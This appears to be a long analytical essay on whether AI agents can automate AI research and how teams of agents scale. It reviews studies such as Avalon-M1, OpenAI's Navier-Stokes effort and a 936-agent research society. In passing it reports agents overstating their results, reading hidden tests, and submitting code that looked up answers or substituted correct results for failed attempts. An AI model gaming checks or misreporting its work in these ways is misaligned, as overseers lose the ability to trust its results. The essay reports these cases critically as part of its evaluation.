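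Researchers clearly value the agents highly. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But that would leave the other 60% of the team in place, and respondents may have pictured keeping the colleagues who know the most, so their answers are weak evidence of how a laboratory would do if everyone left.

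### Monitoring runs and serving models

The agents' success at OpenAI varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model to answer users' requests.

Inside knowledge could explain some of this gap. Serving code has to suit a company's own models and chips, and an engineer who has worked on it for years may remember which clever change slowed everything else down. Monitoring also needs inside knowledge, because whoever watches a run has to know what a normal one looks like at OpenAI and which warnings are safe to ignore. But an agent can find much of this knowledge in the logs of old runs.

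The simpler explanation is that writing serving code is harder than monitoring a training run. A monitoring agent has to notice a problem and report it, while new serving code has to be both correct and fast, and one mistake can spoil it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the failures as involving "complex inference coding tasks", which human engineers may well fail more often too.

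METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests a way to test whether agents struggle with OpenAI's serving code because they lack inside knowledge or because the work is difficult. OpenAI could give tasks on serving code and on its other internal software to its own engineers and to equally skilled outsiders. If the outsiders fell behind mainly on serving code, inside knowledge would be the likely cause. If both groups struggled with it, the work itself is difficult. For now, difficulty seems the better guess, since agents already handle much of OpenAI's other internal software well.

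### Anthropic's research staff

Anthropic judged in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that the model was still far from being able to replace its research staff. In an earlier Anthropic survey about an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software and instructions around the model (cited in METR, 2026). Much of that work would presumably consist of giving the model the knowledge that a new employee picks up from colleagues.

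A company's assessment of its own models needs outside checking. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated R&D and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk was very low.

METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition that Trammell proposes for his experiment, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. These tasks measure general research ability and involve very little knowledge of Anthropic. A model could do very well on them and still need weeks to learn which of the company's datasets contain errors.

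In September, METR (2026) also tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. If that is right, Opus 5.5 probably couldn't either, which fits Anthropic's own judgment. Neither organization's judgment establishes how much of the shortfall comes from missing knowledge.

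Research can still speed up a lot before AI replaces the staff. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

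### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's models show an even sharper acceleration on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

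In gw's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong user argues for a more ordinary explanation of the sudden drop than AI agents, which researchers began to use heavily at about the same time. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The drop could come from work that people had already done, combined with computing power that OpenAI had not been able to use well. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation unless another accounts for the drop better.

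If gw is right, the acceleration partly reflects institutional knowledge, because OpenAI's staff had spent two years building up ideas that a newcomer would not have had. If agents did cause it, they were working for researchers who knew the company well, so copies did not replace the organization in either case.

Loss is also an indirect measure of research ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

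### Inventing a training method

Giving agents a new research problem to solve alone is a clearer test of what they can do without experienced colleagues. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports.

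This standard is demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had already turned out well, and most human researchers would not have invented it in the same time either. Two newer models had learned about the method in training and did better, but they still didn't fully solve the task, so not knowing the method wasn't the only obstacle. These models were also more capable in general, so it is unclear how much the knowledge itself helped.

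Prime Intellect, an AI company, suspected that agents in its own experiments had few new ideas because they paid too much attention to existing solutions, so it ran newer models without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled ones in the literature. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. They all lacked the same outside information, so these differences must come from the models themselves.

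### Research questions without a known answer

One way to separate missing knowledge from poor judgment is to give an agent the information and see whether it still fails. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model normally receives. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

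They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents also had good ideas. Their initial hypotheses were similar to the authors', although the agents had seen none of the authors' work on the question. They then abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses after small tests that could not show whether they were true. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewing author called a "huge leap".

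The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples. But the reviewers listed these flaws among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents usually added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to redesign the study. Both spent less than half of their budget, even though they could see how much remained.

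So the agents had most of the information they needed and used it badly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. In June, METR (2026) noticed something similar in Claude Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

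Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may have preferred their own way of answering the question, though most of their criticisms seem too basic for this to explain the result. Stronger models might do considerably better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

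The distinction between knowledge and judgment isn't always sharp. Researchers learn which criticisms are fatal to a paper by writing papers and having them rejected, and much of this skill is tacit. But the skill is useful in any laboratory in the field, so an AI developer could in principle train it into a model once. This process may have started at OpenAI. People there credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgment.

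For a firm with a million copies, poor judgment is more dangerous in the short run than a lack of inside knowledge. Copies with the same weights tend to make similar mistakes, so thousands of them might give up on a lighter pump casing after the same unconvincing test. A better model would correct that in every copy at once, but the copies would still have to find out from the pump firm why the last casing cracked.

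## What happens when agents are added to a team

Copies that tend to make the same mistakes may gain little from working as a team. Researchers have begun to measure how much teams of agents achieve, mostly with fewer than a hundred agents on tasks that take a day or less.

Eight agents usually use far more computing power than one, so they may do better simply by doing more work. Researchers have to give a single agent as much computing power as the whole team to find out whether dividing the work helps, and they have to compare the team with agents that work alone to find out whether communication helps.

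### More agents with more computing power

Anthropic tested unusually large teams of agents for its Claude Opus 5.5 system card. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams ranged from one to a hundred agents, that their tasks lasted 24 hours, and that scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns. This is fairly close to the experiment Trammell proposes. But a hundred agents working for a day can use far more computing power than one, so the result doesn't show how much they gained from working together. The diminishing returns could come from a λ below 1 or from teams getting close to Trammell's ceiling.

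AReaL-RSI, a system in which a leader agent guides several researcher agents, had a similar advantage. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, compared it with OpenAI's Codex on tasks that included rewriting programs to run faster on graphics chips. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, the team made the programs 8.6 times as fast as the originals on average, and Codex made them 6.3 times as fast. But each researcher agent had an hour per program, as much as Codex had in total, so the team probably used several times as much computing power.

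Other experiments measure only the resources that teams use. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications with the model Kimi K2. The number of tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, so they describe eight as roughly the most efficient size. But the total number of tokens kept rising. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens for an application and eight agents need 400,000 in total, for example, the number per agent has halved, but the application takes four times as many tokens. This test is good evidence that larger teams use more tokens, but it doesn't show that eight is a good size, because it didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

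### One agent with the whole team's budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to keep computing power equal. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams in the main comparison had up to four agents. Each structure had the same budget of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial, so a team member could do less than an agent working alone. The average success rates, in percent, were:

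| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Agents who never communicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Common office tasks | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent could read the news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. Making an object in Minecraft only required an agent to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft it. Teams split this into three jobs, including checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and spent much of their budget on messages.

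Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did about as well as single agents. Kim and colleagues suggest using a team only if one agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. This rule of thumb is reasonable, but it rests on six benchmarks, some of which don't fit it. Teams with a coordinator scored lower than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, while agents who debated as equals raised the score on office tasks from 63% to 66%. Whether the work divides naturally seems to matter at least as much as how often a single agent succeeds.

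Each trial also had a budget of only 4,800 tokens, or about ten pages of text, so a few messages could crowd out much of the work. Agents that can work for a day are less constrained by this. But the budgets may not have been fully equal. Teams with a coordinator succeeded almost as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which suggests that they used more tokens. If so, the table makes teams look better than they would on equal budgets.

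### Training an organization

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained a model to work in teams. Their Avalon-M1-Mini has 120 billion weights, which makes it much less capable than the leading models. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, giving each a role and a set of tools. All the copies have the same weights. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of what any other copy has done.

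In training, the whole organization received one reward for its joint result, and the method made no attempt to work out which agent deserved the credit. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, gave the agents a reason to work in parallel. Zarov and colleagues then tested the model on its own and with different numbers of hires. They also tested one agent that had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the eight-hire organization, and eight agents that worked alone before another copy chose the best answer. The scores, in percent, were:

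| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, same tokens as eight hires | Eight agents working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web search | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Hard software repairs | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
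| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Eight hires raised the proof score from 23.8% to 39.0%, but one agent with the same number of tokens scored 38.8%. Across the 11 benchmarks on which the organization beat a single agent, giving the single agent more tokens produced about four-fifths of the gain. Teams did not generally help with coding. Two hires improved the score on software repairs, but eight lowered it, and every team did worse than one agent on command-line tasks.

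The main benefit was speed. An organization with eight hires took 48 minutes per proof problem, while the single agent took 132 minutes to produce the same number of tokens. On average, the single agent took about three times as long. These times are calculated by assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens a second, so they exclude any delay from a shortage of chips.

Nine agents, including the chief executive, did about the same work as one agent in a third of the time. This implies a λ of 0.5, since 9^0.5 is 3. Davidson and Houlden use a similar value, 0.6, in their takeoff model. This agreement should be given little weight, because most of these tasks are short and have known answers, and a result from nine agents is very weak evidence of how a million would perform.

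The benefit of extra agents also depended on how open the task was. Across Avalon's long training tasks, an organization with N specialists wrote a number of lines of code roughly proportional to N^0.41. The exponent was 0.66 for tasks where many approaches could work, but 0.31 for tasks where the software had to meet a fixed specification or had a single answer. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and leaving the chief executive out of N understates the exponents. Even so, the difference suggests that a firm could use more copies to explore several new pump designs than to finish one it had already settled in detail.

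Results were much the same on longer tasks. On 49 research and engineering problems with a 12-hour limit, organizations with two and four hires overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points ahead, respectively. The organization with eight hires finished slightly behind it.

### Agents who communicate and agents who work alone

The agents who never communicated did badly in most of the tests by Kim and colleagues because the system joined their answers together without comparing them. When Zarov and colleagues added a copy to choose the best of eight independent answers, the organization's average lead across 14 benchmarks was less than one percentage point. Much of the apparent benefit of communication in the earlier study may therefore have come from checking the answers.

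The independent agents did best on web search, where at least one of eight attempts often succeeds and a correct answer is easy to recognize. They did much worse on professional tasks, which require combining different pieces of work. They also took nearly twice as long as the organization, because choosing among the eight attempts had to wait for the slowest one.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger comparison in which agents looked for security flaws in software, a task that divides easily. In one arrangement, 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview could use a shared forum and search anywhere in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. In the other, each agent searched an assigned part of the code alone, and together they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

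The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of its finds were outside the directories that Anthropic had assigned to those agents. Within those directories, the two methods seemed to find a similar number of flaws per token. The group may have done better because it was free to choose where to look, and agents could have that freedom without a forum. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so there is a good case for using both.

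Sharing findings can also make a team's results worse. Zhou and colleagues had four agents speed up programs while working independently, sharing findings, or sharing findings and taking specialized roles. With GPT-6 Astra, sharing findings without assigning roles improved the result on all four tasks. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, it made the finished program 13% slower on one task and 31% slower on another. It helped on a third, and no Luna team solved the fourth. Combining sharing with roles gave the best result in all seven cases that could be compared.

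One explanation is that agents that share findings converge on the same approach, while roles keep some of them working on different ones. But the roles also came with their own written knowledge and procedures, which could have helped even without specialization. Zhou and colleagues did not report repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### What coordination costs

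*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded the messages and file activity in 1,902 runs in which up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small Python programs. In one task, each agent had part of a specification and the team had to put the parts together. Teams of two sent an average of 6 messages, teams of four sent 29 and teams of eight sent 71. All of them succeeded, so the larger teams sent more messages to get the same result. The specification had only four parts, and in teams of eight, the agents without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for all four.

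As teams grew, the number of messages at first rose almost as fast as the number of possible pairs of agents, but much of the increase came from introductions early in the run. In the longest task, which had enough steps to occupy 16 agents, teams of 8 and teams of 16 both sent about 47 messages. The larger teams had mostly switched from writing to individuals to addressing everyone at once.

This saving is smaller than it looks, because a message to the whole team counts as one message no matter how many agents read it. Teams of 8 sent about 35 messages to individuals and 12 to the whole team, while teams of 16 sent about 12 to individuals and 34 to the whole team. If every recipient reads every message, that makes about 120 readings in the smaller team and over 500 in the larger one. The copies' owner pays for the tokens used in each reading, even though copies can read very fast.

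Shared files reduce the number of tokens agents output when many of them need the same facts. When eight agents were assembling the specification, requiring them to coordinate through files cut their output tokens by about 42%. But when each agent only had to pass its result to the next, teams of eight already used files, and the requirement increased output tokens by about 10%. With 16 agents on the longest task, it nearly doubled the number of tokens without improving the success rate.

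Agents had access to hidden tests in most of these runs and sometimes read them, which makes the success rates less reliable. Destefanis and Aste saw the shift from messages to files again after removing that access. They also found that identical teams could behave very differently. In one setup, teams averaged 31 messages in the first set of runs and 2 in another, so a single run is weak evidence about how a team works.

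Avalon's organizations spent 12% of their working time on coordination with one hire (two agents) and 30% with eight (nine agents). Zarov and colleagues compare this with two formulas for the share of time spent on coordination. If each channel between two agents takes up a share c of each agent's time, n agents who all talk to one another spend c(n − 1), while agents in a reporting hierarchy spend 2c(n − 1)/n on average. Starting from 12% for two agents, the first formula gives 96% for nine agents and the second gives 21%. The observed 30% is much closer to the figure for a hierarchy.

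A poor structure can waste most of a team's effort. In January 2026, the coding company Cursor described the problems it had before its agents succeeded in writing a web browser from scratch. At first all the agents had equal status and had to lock a shared file before claiming a task. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks, but the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the whole project. Cursor had more success when it divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without having to coordinate with other workers.

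### Which human problems return

Some of these problems also occur in large firms. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, which closely resembles the story of the foundry's sand, agents had to write an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one agent for each step, failed all ten.

The agent for the seventh step was told to pass on the tax without rounding it, and the agent for the eighth was told to round everything at the end. In smaller teams, one agent had both steps and could see how they fitted together. In teams of eight, the agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. They had all the information they needed, but more conversation didn't help because no agent was responsible for the connection between the two steps.

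Anthropic tested whether agents can combine facts that only some of them know. Groups of four chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts everyone knew favored the worse option, while each agent also knew something that favored the better one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups using most of the Claude models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time. Human groups make the same mistake of discussing mainly what everyone already knows. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, were right about 85% of the time.

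If all the relevant facts about a casing fit into one copy's context, the pump firm should probably give them to one copy instead of holding a meeting. If they don't fit, which is likely with twenty years of records, the firm has to rely on each copy to notice which of its facts are important to the others.

Duplication can be worse among copies than among people. When 30 copies started building a game at once, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to build impressive things, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Copies with similar contexts therefore tend to pick the same projects, rather than picking at random as the earlier calculation assumed. Without someone to assign the projects, they could waste far more than a third of their effort.

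Other burdens of adding people to a team are smaller with agents. Brooks's late project lost a month of an engineer's time to training new people, but Avalon's organizations needed only minutes to make up for what they lost by hiring. On research questions with a fixed working time, they did worse than a single agent only when both had three minutes. New agents can also take on any role immediately and read a colleague's entire record instead of asking for a summary.

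This is partly because the tasks' instructions and files included nearly everything a new agent needed. The experiments therefore measure the burden of coordinating with other agents, but little of that of learning about an organization.

### What training changes

Telling agents how to organize themselves has had little effect. When Destefanis and Aste named one agent as coordinator, the others didn't communicate through it any more than before, and teams didn't succeed more reliably. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Giving some teams assigned roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

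The choice of model mattered more. In teams of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few of them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while also working on one another's files. Better models can therefore reduce conflicts, but this may be because their agents work together less.

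Avalon's organizations became more hierarchical during training without being told to. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The lead was usually the main builder and spent only 6.5% of its actions on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Those specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read one another's. Early plans usually assigned each agent one component of a program. Later plans more often had one agent build the program while others tested and reviewed it. This avoids some of the gaps between components that caused the eight invoice agents to fail.

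Brooks recommended a similar arrangement for people, which he called a surgical team. Wu and colleagues designed a version by hand for five web applications. It completed 84% of the required functions, while MetaGPT, an older system that also gives agents roles, completed 51%. But it used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT.

Agents can also form a hierarchy without being trained for a particular kind of team. In the Opus 5.5 tests that Zarov and colleagues describe, a team of a hundred agents had only messaging tools. When the team wrote computer-checkable proofs, about a dozen agents took charge of the others under the lead agent. On a knowledge-base task, agents running the same model kept a flat structure. These results make it less likely that hierarchies are just a product of Avalon's training.

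Training made Avalon's coordination more useful, but the organizations also used more computing power on communication as training went on. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the organizations' scores rose too. After training, working with eight hires instead of alone raised Avalon's score by an average of 3.6 percentage points over 16 benchmarks. Adding the eight hires lowered the score of Nemotron 3 Super, which started from the same base model but had different training, by an average of 2.7 points.

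That difference is encouraging, but Nemotron may have been unfamiliar with the hiring and messaging tools, and Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. They also trained for only 200 steps, far fewer than leading companies use. Eight hires still made Avalon worse at repairing software and at command-line work, the kinds of task on which an AI company would most want its copies to cooperate.

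## What very large groups of agents have achieved

AI companies and laboratories have also run groups a hundred to a thousand times larger than Avalon's, on problems whose answers nobody knew. They rarely ran a smaller group on the same problem, so these cases are better evidence of what large groups can do than of how much their size helped.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations do allow this. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit,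 although its energy stays finite.

OpenAI began work on September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two of the institute's Millennium Prize problems. It tried a new internal model, still in training, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could send messages to one another. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, so some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth while others looked for a breakdown.

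OpenAI also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.

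They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, so the enlarged effort took at most about 38 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

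The agents worked out the mathematics, but OpenAI's staff made the decisions a research director would make. They chose the problems, divided the versions among the groups, dropped the other problems when one looked promising and decided when the groups should share results. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. In Trammell's terms, the staff supplied much of the parallelization technology.

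The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If there were 10,000 agents, each sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote 13 million tokens. That many agents make about 50 million possible pairs, so there was one message for every 18 or 19 pairs. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, which is ten times the token budget for a trial in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where messages could use up tokens needed for the work. Coordination on this scale therefore seems to leave enough tokens for the work, although the figures leave out the tokens the agents read. There may also have been more agents, since 10,000 counts only those running at the same time in one group.

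OpenAI did not test one agent working alone on the problem, and a fair comparison would have been impossible. At the 50 tokens a second that Zarov and colleagues assume, one agent would need 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. But 1,000 agents could write that many in a month, and 100 agents could do so in ten months. Nobody knows whether they would also have found the proof. The Euler result suggests that a smaller group might have, since about 100 agents were enough to solve that well-known open problem. The main benefit of using 10,000 agents may have been getting the answer in days.

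In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. At the same number of tokens per copy, a million copies would cost about $650 million.

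The agents also had an excellent public starting point. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy was very different from that of most specialists. They built an infinite series of smooth solutions and combined them into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The Millennium problem requires a smooth force, so the missing step was well defined.

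The rumor that started the effort was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had in fact used AI to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, which is not a Millennium problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, and that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had adopted it after learning of their progress. Bubeck denied the rumors about the proof's origins and said the model had solved its own Euler problem by completely different means. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release, but the company can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

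Even the inaccurate rumor was useful, because it suggested that these problems were within reach of AI.

### Leads from millions of brain cells

Biologists can divide their analysis among thousands of agents more easily than mathematicians can divide a proof, but the result is harder to check. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, published in October 2026, describes a project with Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI that used data from an atlas of the mouse brain. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers made the atlas by disabling 1,947 genes linked to disease and measuring how gene activity changed in more than 7.7 million cells.

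The agents used an OpenAI model called GPT-Rosalind. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that all 1,946 finished in 32 minutes. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), agents separately analyzed the cells' responses, searched the scientific literature and connected the two. The system then joined their findings into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible biological mechanisms. An agent studying one gene probably needs little from an agent studying another until this last step.

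PerturbAI estimates that a person would need months to a year for the same analysis, but it assumed how long reviewing each gene and paper would take, and nobody timed a human team. If all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes, they did about 1,040 hours of work, which would take one agent about six weeks without a break.

The researchers compared the group's reports with those of a single agent. Experts saw 20 pairs of reports without knowing which was which and gave 60 judgments. They preferred the group's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. But the single agent had apparently read much less. In the largest workload it cited 11 sources, while the group cited more than 700. A single agent that worked for six weeks might have done as well. The experts' preferences also don't show that the group's explanations were correct, because the experts were judging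 how novel and well supported the explanations seemed.

One lead concerns a gene called Dctn1. When researchers disrupted it, genes involved in making cholesterol became more active, so cholesterol transport may be involved in the death of nerve cells. To test this, researchers would have to change cholesterol transport in living cells or animals and see what happens to the nerve cells. The other explanations in the reasoning atlas would also need to be tested in living cells or animals.

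The agents therefore sped up only the middle of the project. Suppose it takes three months to produce the data, six months for people to analyze them and a year to test the best lead. Cutting the analysis to half an hour shortens the project from 21 months to 15, making it 1.4 times as fast. Better analysis could save more time if it leads the laboratory to the right experiment sooner, but that will become clear only as the laboratory results arrive.

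Other groups of agents in biology have been similar in size or larger. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports the objection that presenting an AI system as the discoverer is misleading, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. Scientific Computing World's *Stanford deploys 37,000 AI agents to create a virtual biotech* describes agents that were organized like a biotechnology company and analyzed tens of thousands of clinical trials.

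### A society of 936 agents

Agents had much more freedom in an experiment that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how it grew from one laboratory to 35 over twelve weeks. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, produced 936 studies. In most of these, agents trained or examined small open-weight language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

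The agents sent only about 9,500 messages in twelve weeks, or about ten each. They coordinated mainly through what they published. They shared a preprint server and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files.

The agents were good at checking numbers. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 publicly corrected themselves before a study came out, often within hours of announcing a result. When agents recomputed the main findings of other studies from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was right, so the agents were also willing to report failures.

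Checking worked much less well when the agents read only the papers. One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test, referees who saw only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct result. An agent that saw the editor's warning checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper.

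The agents were also poor at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was none. Agents once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into programs and ran them on the original data. About half of the major criticisms and a fifth of the minor ones overturned the main conclusion of the study they addressed. So a study could report its numbers accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw in two individual papers.

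Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigor and for not overstating their claims, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. These ratings may be somewhat unreliable, because none of the 21 text-only AI judges also tested in the experiment could pass a simple check with scrambled words.

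There was a much larger gap in a second comparison, between 125 agent studies of continual learning and 166 human papers on the subject from leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method. For the agents, the figures were 20% and 11%. The comparison is harsh on the agents because the conferences selected papers partly for novelty, whereas nobody selected the agents' studies. Selection probably explains some of the gap, but the gap seems too large for that to be the only cause.

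The society also accumulated surprisingly little knowledge. If later studies had built on earlier ones, long chains of citations should have formed, but the chains were no longer than chance would produce. Accumulation is part of Henrich's collective brain, and a large population doesn't supply it by itself.

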